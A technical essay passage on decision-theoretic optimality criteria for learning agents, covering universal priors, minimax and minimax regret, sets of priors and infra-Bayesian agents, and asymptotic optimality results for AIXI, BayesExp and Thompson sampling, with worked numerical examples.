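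Some statements do meet this standard, because the probabilities that two universal priors assign to a string never differ by more than a fixed factor. If the machines that define the priors have translators of at most 100 bits in each direction, that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰ at most, however long the string. By contrast, the ratio can grow without limit even for two nearly identical coins. A coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads is 1.02ⁿ times as likely as a fair coin to land heads n times in a row, which exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ after about 3,500 heads.

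Every universal prior eventually becomes almost certain that a long run of ones will continue, but how long the run must be depends on the machine that defines the prior. For any given length, such as a million ones, some universal prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on a sequence that switches to zeros right after them. McQueen and Müller therefore restrict the theory's predictions mainly to long strings, and they admit that there is no definition of how long is long enough. They compare this to physicists' use of approximations that require some quantity to be "small".

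Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. On-policy convergence holds for every universal prior, so the agent learns to predict the results of following its own policy, but whether that policy is good depends on the universal Turing machine used to define the prior.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a more elaborate example of the same strategy. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both. The paper uses Solomonoff's prior over universes and acknowledges that this replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. It then proves that, for every machine and encoding, the prior does not treat the agent's policy and its environment as independent.

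A policy and an environment can share code. Suppose each needs 1,000 bits on its own, but a program for both needs only 1,050 because they use the same subroutines. The prior then gives this pair far more weight than it would if the two were independent. Changing the machine alters each program's length by at most a constant, and for any constant, some pairs share more code than it can offset.

In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an agent that sees the connection between them can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The theorem guarantees that every machine produces some such connections, but not that a given machine connects the agent strongly enough to its actual opponent. The universes in the proof are contrived, as the paper says.

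The paper also proves a negative result about agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and assume that they will afterwards behave as they predict. For any number of steps, there is a machine and a computable environment for which the agent's predictions converge to the truth, but its behaviour never converges to what is best according to its own beliefs. The proof adapts the dogmatic prior and refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues (2023) that the condition needed for convergence holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses.

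If the planning horizon instead grows without limit and the agents' calculations become ever more accurate, interacting agents reach a subjective equilibrium under every universal prior that a computation can approximate from below. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that the agent never takes. For example, an agent that avoids the better arm for fear of hell is already responding optimally to what it believes.

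## Worst-case criteria: minimax, minimax regret and sets of priors

If no prior is better justified than the others, we could judge each policy by its worst result instead of its average. Wald proposed this for statistics in 1939. His minimax rule picks the decision rule whose highest risk, over all states, is as low as possible. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, reports that Wald used priors to prove theorems but suggested minimax for problems in which the statistician has no prior. Wald defended this only mildly, saying that since nobody knows which state Nature has chosen, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted to maximise the risk.

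### Least favourable priors

In the urn problem, "green only" has a risk of 3 if the ball came from urn 1 and 1.2 if it came from urn 2. For "blue or green" the risks are 1 and 3.6. Using "green only" with probability 0.59 and "blue or green" with probability 0.41 gives a risk of 2.18 for either urn, and no rule has a lower maximum risk. We can find this mixture by plotting the two risks of every rule in a plane and growing a square from the origin until it touches the plotted region. The rule at the point of contact is minimax. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* uses the same construction to prove that a minimax rule exists whenever there are finitely many states.

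But the mixture reintroduces a prior, because it is Bayes-optimal when urn 1 has a probability of 6/11, or about 55 per cent. Under that prior, "green only", "blue or green" and the mixture all have an average risk of 2.18. Statisticians call this prior least favourable because a Bayesian can get a lower average risk under any other prior.

Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives the general argument. A rule's average risk, under any prior, can't exceed its highest risk. The lowest average risk attainable under a prior is therefore a lower bound on everyone's highest risk:

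lowest average risk under the prior ≤ minimax risk ≤ highest risk of the Bayes-optimal rule

If a Bayes-optimal rule's worst-case risk equals its average risk under the prior, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. This happens, for example, when the rule has the same risk in every state.

The environment class and the loss determine this prior, so nobody has to choose it. In the urn problem, changing the losses for the two mistakes from 10 and 6 to 1 each raises the least favourable probability of urn 1 from 55 to 67 per cent.

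With infinitely many states, there may be no least favourable prior. When we estimate a normal mean, for example, the sample mean is only a limit of Bayes rules. It is still minimax, because its risk is constant and the lowest average risk approaches that constant as the prior widens. It is also minimax when we estimate ten means at once, with a risk of 10, even though the James–Stein estimator dominates it. James–Stein is minimax too, because its risk approaches 10 as the true means grow. A minimax rule can thus be dominated, unless it is the only minimax rule.

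### Estimating a rate from 100 trials

Suppose we observe X successes in n = 100 independent trials and want to estimate the success rate θ under squared-error loss. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion, X/100, whose risk is θ(1 − θ)/100.

To find a minimax estimator, we can look for a Bayes-optimal one with constant risk. Take a prior whose weight at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), known as a beta(a, b) prior. The Bayes-optimal estimate is then (X + a)/(n + a + b), as if we had already seen a successes and b failures. Its risk is

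[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)².

The terms with θ and θ² cancel if a = b = √n/2, which is 5 for 100 trials. The minimax estimate is therefore (X + 5)/110, and its risk is 25/110², or about 0.00207, whatever the true rate is. (Unlike in the urn problem, no randomising is necessary. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, showed that this is so whenever the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is.)

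| True rate | Risk of the sample proportion | Risk of the minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimate lowers the worst-case risk by 17 per cent, but has more than twice the risk of the sample proportion at a rate of 0.1 and about twenty times its risk at 0.01. Its risk is lower only for rates between 0.29 and 0.71. With 10,000 trials, that range shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.57.

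The least favourable prior is also hard to accept as anyone's opinion. For 100 trials it is beta(5, 5), which puts about 95 per cent of its weight on rates between 0.21 and 0.79. For 10,000 trials it is beta(50, 50), which puts the same share between 0.40 and 0.60. An opinion about a drug's success rate shouldn't depend on how many patients someone plans to treat, or on the loss. But if we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count for more when θ is near 0 or 1, the sample proportion becomes minimax and the uniform prior becomes least favourable.

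Comparing two rates gives an even odder prior. If two treatments are tried on 50 patients each, the minimax estimate of the difference between their success rates is 10/11 of the observed difference. Hoff derives it from a prior that puts all its weight on cases where the two rates add to 1. Someone with this prior would be certain that if one treatment cures 30 per cent of patients, the other cures 70 per cent.

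However, a worst-case guarantee can cover a wide range of distributions without a prior over them. Suppose the 100 observations can be any numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution of unknown shape, and we want to estimate its mean. Adding 5 to their sum and dividing by 110 is still minimax, with the same highest risk of 0.00207, because for any given mean the observations vary most when each is either 0 or 1, so that is the hardest case. A Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to all the possible shapes.

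### Savage's objections and the frequentist replies

Leonard Savage, later a leading Bayesian, reviewed Wald's book in 1951. He objected that minimax is ultra-pessimistic when applied to income, and that it can lead people to ignore strong evidence.

Suppose a firm can launch a product, which earns 10 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, or do nothing and earn 0. A survey identifies the market correctly 99 times in 100. If the firm launches only after a favourable survey, its expected income is 9.9 in a good market and −0.01 in a bad one. Doing nothing earns 0 in either market, so a firm that maximises its lowest expected income will never launch, whatever the survey shows.

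Savage's remedy was to apply minimax to regret instead of income. A firm that never launches has a regret of 10 in a good market. If it follows the survey, its regret is at most 0.1, so it has a reason to use the evidence. Loss and regret are the same in the urn and rate problems, because anyone who knew the true state could avoid all loss.

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, responds to a later objection that minimax regret has the same flaw. Giovanni Parmigiani had found relevant experiments that someone minimising regret would never pay for. Sadler replies that a Bayesian would also never pay for some relevant experiments. He adds that one can always devise an experiment worth paying for under minimax regret, whereas in some problems no experiment has any value under minimax income.

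Regret has a different weakness, which is that it depends on options nobody takes. Suppose a farmer chooses among crops with these yields:

| Crop | Dry year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Millet | 7 | 2 |
| Barley | 3 | 5 |
| Rice | 0 | 7 |

If only millet and barley are available, millet's highest regret is 3, in a wet year, and barley's is 4, in a dry year, so the farmer plants millet. If rice is also available, the best possible yield in a wet year rises from 5 to 7. The highest regret is now 5 with millet, 4 with barley and 7 with rice, so the farmer switches to barley because of a crop he doesn't plant. A similar shift occurs if he can divide the field. The share of millet that minimizes the highest regret falls from 4/7 to 2/7 when rice becomes available, even though the share of rice is still zero. A Bayesian with a fixed prior would never switch from millet to barley because rice became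 available.

Savage defended his rule as a way for a group to act together when its members disagree. He thought individuals don't need it, because they always have some opinion about the probabilities. A choice's highest regret over all states equals its highest average regret over all priors, since a prior can put all its weight on the worst state. Minimising this regret therefore makes "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion", in Savage's words, as small as possible. It also makes sense for rice to matter to a group, because some members may want to plant it, and this changes what counts as a fair compromise.

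This is close to what we want from an optimality claim, which should give people with different priors a reason to accept it. It falls short because each member may still know of a rule that is better under their own prior. Savage also thought it was difficult to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to count. By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

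Some frequentists, who do without priors, still defend worst-case criteria. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* argues that the complete class theorem only identifies Bayes rules as local optima, meaning that no other rule improves on them in every state at once. He says that many of these rules are terrible and that the theorem doesn't help in choosing among them. In his view, minimax does provide a complete procedure, and when the resulting rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, the procedure has also found that prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism is meant as a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation.

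The rate example partly supports each of them. Beta(5, 5) explains why (X + 5)/110 works well when the rate is near one half. But no Bayesian would have arrived at that prior by thinking about the rate, and the explanation doesn't justify using the estimate when the rate is probably near 0.1.

I think the best argument for worst-case analysis is that it exposes failures that other criteria miss. Hoff describes an estimator of a normal mean, due to Joseph Hodges, that returns the sample mean, or 0 if the sample mean is within n^(−1/4) of 0. For any fixed true mean, it is eventually as good as the sample mean, and it is much better if the true mean is exactly 0. But suppose we have 10,000 observations with variance 1 and a true mean of 0.05. The cut-off is 0.1, so the estimator almost always returns 0. Its squared error is then 0.0025, which is 25 times the risk of the sample mean. With 100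 million observations and a true mean of 0.005, its squared error is 2,500 times the risk of the sample mean. At any sample size, the estimator is bad for some true mean, but that mean changes as the data accumulate, so we don't notice the problem if we look at one true mean at a time.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret for general agents

Minimax value cannot distinguish between policies for a general agent. The class of all computable environments includes one that always gives a reward of 0, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on this environment, and every policy is Bayes-optimal for it. Similarly, in statistics, if the mean and variance of a normal distribution are both unknown and the variance has no upper limit, every estimator of the mean has infinite worst-case risk. Hoff calls them all "trivially minimax". In the statistical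 problem, one can divide the loss by the variance, so that estimators are no longer penalised for noise inherent in the data.

Regret has a similar effect for agents. In the environment where reward is always 0, even the best policy gets nothing, so every policy has zero regret and the environment no longer affects the comparison.

Leike works out the regret in Hutter's two worlds, where the first action fixes the reward at 1 or 0 forever. Over m steps, an agent that always starts with the same action has a regret of 0 in one world and m in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. For these two worlds, the coin toss therefore minimises the maximum expected regret, and the least favourable prior gives the worlds equal weight. But the regret still grows in proportion to m.

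The problem gets worse when there are more possible traps, as in a combination lock with two buttons and a code of length L. The agent earns nothing during the first L steps, while it enters a code. If the whole code is right, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, but if it makes any mistake, it gets 0 forever. There is one environment for each of the 2^L possible codes, and the agent learns nothing about the right code until it has finished entering its own.

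Give all codes equal weight. Any policy, however clever, then enters the right code with probability 2^(−L). An agent that knew the code would earn m − L over m steps, so the average regret of every policy is

(1 − 2^(−L))(m − L).

By Hoff's inequality, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least as high. For L = 10 and m = 1,000, that is about 989 out of a possible 990. (This calculation and the next one are this text's own, not published results.)

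A variant of the lock settles the question for the class of all computable environments. Let the secret code have m symbols, and let the agent receive a reward of 1 at each step for as long as all its actions have matched the code, and 0 from its first mistake onward. If all codes are equally likely, the agent is still on track after t steps with probability 2^(−t), so its average total reward is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−m), which is just under 1. The best policy for any given code earns m, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least m − 1 + 2^(−m), or about 999 for m = 1,000.

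When there are two actions, an agent that chooses each action by a fair coin toss reaches this bound. In any environment, its first t actions match the best policy's with probability 2^(−t), so its expected reward at step t is at least 2^(−t) times the best policy's. Summing the shortfalls over m steps gives a regret of at most m − 1 + 2^(−m). The coin-tosser is therefore a minimax-regret agent for the class of all computable environments.

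So minimax regret does rule out some policies here, including every deterministic one, since each of those has a worst-case regret of m. It also doesn't depend on a chosen prior. But the worst-case regrets of any two policies differ by at most one unit of reward, however large m is, and the policies that minimax regret selects are absurd. To reach the minimum, an agent must choose its button by tossing a fair coin at each step for as long as every reward so far has been 1. Even if it has pressed the left button 500 times and received the full reward each time, it must still press the right one with probability one half, because the next symbol of a secret code could be anything.

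The regret guarantees that statisticians admire avoid this problem by limiting what a mistake can do. In Steinhardt's main example, someone bets on horses after seeing how a billion other people have bet. Over many races, a suitable method does almost as well as the best of them, whatever process determines the winners. If each race costs a bettor between 0 and 1, a standard method keeps the regret over m races below √(m · ln N / 2) for N other bettors. That is at most 322 over 10,000 races, or about 0.03 per race. This works because the bets don't affect the horses, and because each race reveals how every other bettor did. Someone at the lock never sees what the other codes would have earned. (For agents whose actions do matter, similar guarantees need environments that allow recovery from mistakes.)

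Steinhardt also extends the method to compete with all Turing machines instead of a billion bettors. The guarantee then includes a penalty that grows with a machine's position in a list, so someone has to order the list, much as they would choose a universal prior. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the data, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating.

### Between one prior and all of them

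Using one prior may seem too specific and guarding against every environment too cautious, so a compromise is to choose a set of priors and rank each policy by its lowest expected value under any prior in the set. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic foundation in 1989. It is equivalent to Bayes-optimality when the set contains a single prior and to minimax value when it contains all priors.

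In the coin game, suppose we know only that the probability of fair coins is between 50 and 95 per cent. The lowest average across this range is 0.34 for always guessing 1, 0.28 for always guessing 2 and 0.45 for the one-toss learner, so the learner is best. If the range is 90 to 99 per cent, always guessing 1 is best, with a lowest average of 0.47 against 0.44 for the learner. The best choice therefore depends on the set of priors, just as it would depend on a single prior.

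Infra-Bayesianism, introduced by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel in 2020, is a theory of learning agents based on sets of this kind. It is motivated by the concern that no hypothesis an agent can work with describes its environment exactly, because the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be incomplete. For example, it might specify only that every second observation is a 1, which amounts to a set of environments, one for each way of filling in the other observations. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across this set.

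An agent that judges options by their worst case over a set of priors can abandon its own plan when new evidence arrives. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is blue, the player wins. Otherwise, the player is told that it is not blue and must bet on red or green. Before the draw, planning to bet on green is better, because it wins with any green or blue ball, a chance of exactly 2/3. Planning to bet on red could have a chance as low as 1/3, if none of the balls are blue. If the player then hears that the ball isn't blue and updates each prior in the usual way, the chance of green could be as low as 0, if there are no green balls, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. The player therefore bets on red.

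The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by counting the reward the player would have received if the ball had been blue. Each prior in the set has a number, called an offset, equal to the expected reward from the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. If k of the 60 balls are green, the offset is (60 − k)/90. Betting on green then scores k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is 2/3 for every k. Betting on red scores 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the player stays with green. The drawback is that the update depends on the rewards as well as the evidence, so two agents with the same set of priors and the same observations can end up with different sets if their rewards differ.

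### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this type. It handles small problems in which the situation is the same at every step. The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture takes a weighted average of the hypotheses, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture, named after the economist Frank Knight, uses no weights and considers only the worst hypothesis.

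With a single prior, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems, as it should. Aryal and colleagues also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to how it expects the agent to choose. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it was given the full rules and the accuracy beforehand, so this experiment didn't involve learning or worst cases.

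The next task was a bandit whose payout probabilities can change at every step, possibly to the agent's disadvantage. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4, even if the first seems to be paying more. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, which occurs when the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of extreme probabilities. One that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per step.

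This is a weak baseline because, as the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent maximises its worst-case reward, which doesn't give it the lowest worst-case regret. An agent that pulled the first arm with probability 0.375 would never have an expected regret above 0.19 per step.

In the most informative task, which contains a trap, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior about which arm is which but only a Knightian mixture of safe and risky worlds, whereas the Bayesian agents have a prior probability for risky worlds. Some Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they always take the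 action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent (prior for risky worlds) | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian (99%) | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian (1%) | 610 | 960 | 65% |
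| 99% | Thompson sampling (99%) | 28.8 | 125 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 595 | 950 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian (1%) | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesians who expect safety and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian who expects danger. This tie fits the theory of least favourable priors, in which preparing for the worst member of a set is often equivalent to having a single pessimistic prior.

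When nearly all worlds are safe, the same caution leads to high regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, close to the maximum of 40 for a safe world, so it must have pulled the worse arm nearly every time. The greedy Bayesian's median regret is about a hundred times lower. Its occasional disasters don't reverse the comparison, since a regret of up to 960 in one world out of a hundred adds less than 10 to the average. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the better arm because that arm might contain a trap, so it never finds out whether it does. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets stuck in the same way, but the infra-Bayesian agent gets stuck merely because its set includes the threat, without anyone putting 99 per cent of the weight on it.

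Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. Whether a designer should prefer this agent depends on how likely risky worlds are and how bad a catastrophe would be, which is the sort of judgement a prior expresses.

### AIXI as a worst-case agent

AIXI's universal prior can be interpreted as a set of priors. Some programs stop producing output, and nobody can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities that the prior gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, say 0.9. The usual interpretation is that the missing 0.1 is the chance of death, after which the agent gets no more reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. The missing 0.1 could then belong to any continuation. Each way of assigning it gives an ordinary probability distribution,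 and these distributions form the set.

The paper evaluates a policy with the Choquet integral, which extends averaging to probabilities that need not be additive. Here it equals the lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, the same as death would, so AIXI's usual value is also a maxmin value.

The two readings differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward is given. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the end means death, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. If the end means ignorance, and the worst possible reward is 1, always choosing action 2 has value 4/3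 and becomes the better policy.

The paper accepts that viewing the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism". A more basic limitation for our question is that the set comes from the universal prior, so it changes with the reference machine. A dogmatic machine gives a set of dogmatic priors.

### Is a set less arbitrary than a prior?

A set of priors can be less arbitrary than a single prior when the limits of the set come from knowledge. An engineer may know from tests that an arm's reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 but not know how to spread probability within that range. Choosing a single prior would then require inventing information. Several people with different priors may also agree on a range that includes all their priors, as in Savage's group.

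But the maxmin rule depends entirely on the edges of the set, which are often the hardest part to justify. Suppose a colleague thinks the second arm in the first bandit could yield anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95, instead of 0.4 to 0.8. The middle of the range is still 0.6, but the worst case is now below the 0.3 that the first arm guarantees. The infra-Bayesian agent will therefore always pull the first arm, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior wouldn't change arms.

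For a general agent, including all universal priors would avoid the choice, but it brings back the problems of minimax value and minimax regret. Some of these priors put nearly all their weight on the environment where reward is always 0, so every policy's lowest average value over the set is 0. This makes the criterion as vacuous as minimax value. If we use regret instead, the priors can concentrate on the worst trap for each policy, which leads to the coin-tosser again.

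A smaller set might include only priors reasonably close to that of an ordinary reference machine, such as those that give every environment at least a thousandth of the weight that the reference prior does. In the worst case, the remaining 999 thousandths all go to the environment that gives 0 reward forever. Every policy's score is then a thousandth of its average value under the reference prior, so policies rank the same as under that prior alone. The best agent for the whole set is therefore the AIXI built for the reference machine, and replacing a thousandth with a millionth would not change this.

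## Optimality in the limit

Averages and worst cases both include a policy's first steps, when the agent knows least and its prior matters most. Asymptotic optimality does not penalize early mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave a strong and a weak definition. Later papers added a third, and none of the three includes a prior.

### Three kinds of convergence

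At any point in an agent's life, we can compare the value of its policy from that point on with the best value still attainable in the true environment. Call the difference the gap:

gap(t) = V*(history before step t) − V^π(history before step t)

Both values cover only future rewards, rescaled at each step to lie between 0 and 1. (Without the rescaling, discounting would shrink every value to 0 and all policies would converge.) The definitions require the following in every environment of the class:

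- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap approaches 0 with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the gap over all steps so far approaches 0 with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap approaches 0.

We can see how they differ in a bandit where one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and γ = 0.95. Three agents have found the better arm but keep checking the worse one.

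| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | no | no | yes |
| In spells of ten pulls, starting one at step t with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| Once at a time, at step t with probability 1/t | yes | yes | yes |

The first agent always has a gap of at least 0.05 when a check is due, but checks become so rare that its average gap goes to zero. The second agent becomes less and less likely to be in the middle of a spell, so its expected gap shrinks. However, new spells keep starting, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and the gap is 0.37 whenever a spell has nine pulls left.

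The third agent also checks infinitely often, for the same reason, but its gap at step t is at most 1/t. This is because a policy's value is an average over the agent's future coin tosses, and this agent never decides in advance to check.

Strong optimality implies the other two, neither of which implies the other in general. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the weak form looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could also demand that the number of serious mistakes grow only logarithmically with time. They chose the weakest version they thought made sense.

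### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) refuted this for any prior that the agent fixes in advance.

The proof uses an environment where one action pays 1/2 at every step. The other action leads into a long stretch without reward and then back to the start. If the agent enters at step t, the stretch is long enough to contain all but 1/t of the agent's remaining discount weight. If a Bayesian agent entered infinitely often, it would learn, by on-policy convergence, that entering is worth almost nothing. But it would still give the true environment at least its prior probability, say 1/1,000, because the probability of a deterministic environment never falls while it fits all the data. Staying out is worth 1/2 in that environment,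 so the agent would value staying out at no less than 1/2,000. The value of entering eventually falls below this, so the agent stops entering.

A second environment behaves identically up to that point but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the neglected action. The agent keeps collecting 1/2, so its reward stays 1/2 below the optimum forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a numerical example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 always gives 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i = 0, 1, 2, …. The discount factor is 0.9.

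At step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt, however long the agent waits, is now worth at most

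(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again, and if the true i is 200, it forgoes half of the attainable reward forever. By the same arithmetic, any failed attempt from step 9 onwards is the last.

With this ordinary prior, the agent explores sensibly and then stops for good reasons, whereas a dogmatic prior can prevent an agent from exploring at all. A different prior would only change which environments the agent fails in.

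This is consistent with Hutter's theorem that if a class of environments has a "self-optimising" policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is self-optimising too. The theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because that class has no self-optimising policy. Such a policy must converge to the best value on every possible history, including histories it would never produce itself, and a history in which the agent has only ever taken action 0 doesn't reveal what action 1 does.

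### The impossibility theorems of 2011

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better than AIXI. They considered deterministic policies in deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results.

The first concerns the strong form. If "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, the value of a strongly optimal policy must approach 1/2. With γ = 0.95, taking "down" six times in a row would reduce the value at the start of the run to 0.37, so from some step T on, the policy never takes "down" six times in a row.

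The proof now changes the environment after step T. "Up" still gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" still gives 0, but the sixth "down" in a row, and every "down" after it, gives 1. The policy never takes "down" six times in a row, so it gets the same observations and rewards as before and acts the same way, and its value is at most 1/2. Always going down from now on would have a value of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The gap therefore stays above a quarter, so the policy isn't strongly optimal. The new environment is computable even if the policy isn't, because the environment's program needs only T and the length of the run. The proof works for every computable discount function, with the length of the run adjusted to fit.

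The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. For any computable policy, some environment simulates it and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. The policy then gets no reward, while the best policy gets 1 at every step. Randomising doesn't help a computable policy much, because the environment can calculate the probabilities and reward only the least likely action.

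This is less serious in practice than it sounds. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy, so it matters mainly if the world contains adversaries or other learners. Smaller classes of environments, such as finite-state Markov decision processes with simple transitions and rewards, avoid the problem. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), some weakly optimal agent is limit-computable. This means that a program can make successive guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

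The third result is that for some discount functions no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Lattimore and Hutter weight the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight lies before step 2t, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. This time "down" gives a reward of 1/4 instead of 0, and unlocks a reward of 1 only if the agent keeps going down from some step t until step 2t. A test that starts at step 1,000 therefore takes another 1,000 steps. If the agent runs such tests infinitely often and there is no reward to unlock, its average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64. If it eventually stops testing, it misses the reward in an environment where the next test would have succeeded, and the gap there is at least 1/8.

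A growing horizon helped the Bayesian agent in processes without traps, but here the necessary exploration grows as fast as the horizon.

### Agents that keep exploring

For geometric discounting, where the horizon is constant, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It searches a list of all deterministic computable environments for the first that fits its history, and follows the best policy for that environment. With probability 1/k at step k, it instead starts a burst of random actions lasting about log k steps. There are infinitely many bursts, and they eventually become longer than the horizon, so sooner or later one happens to follow the best policy long enough to expose a wrong model. The bursts sacrifice little reward, since they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

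BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014, explores more deliberately than an agent that acts at random. Like AIXI, it keeps a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each decision it calculates how much information it can expect to gain over its horizon, measured by how far its probabilities would shift. If the best available gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks towards 0 over time, it follows the most informative policy for a whole horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action for one step.

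In the example where action 1 failed at step 100, the reward from a second attempt never makes up for the reward the agent gives up by trying. But the information from a second attempt grows towards 0.08 bits as the agent waits, because more of the possible starting steps have passed. BayesExp tries again once its threshold falls below that value. Each failure leaves less to learn, so the attempts become rarer but never stop. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

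Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems, is simpler. In general environments, the agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it over a whole horizon, and then draws again. After the failure at step 100, the chance of drawing an environment in which action 1 already gives reward rises towards 1/103, so the agent will almost certainly test action 1 again. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it gets less reward than that environment predicted, and the environment loses weight. An environment that is too pessimistic loses weight whenever the agent draws a better one and gets more reward than the pessimistic one predicted.

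*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. The theorem needs no condition on the discount function, unlike the one about BayesExp. Optimality in mean doesn't imply weak optimality, although some later papers describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. The method isn't strongly optimal, because it keeps each draw for a whole horizon, like the agent with spells of ten pulls.

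This form of optimality is also useful when agents interact. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses it to show that players who know neither the game nor their opponents converge to an equilibrium, and proposes Thompson sampling as a strategy.

### Inq and the strong form

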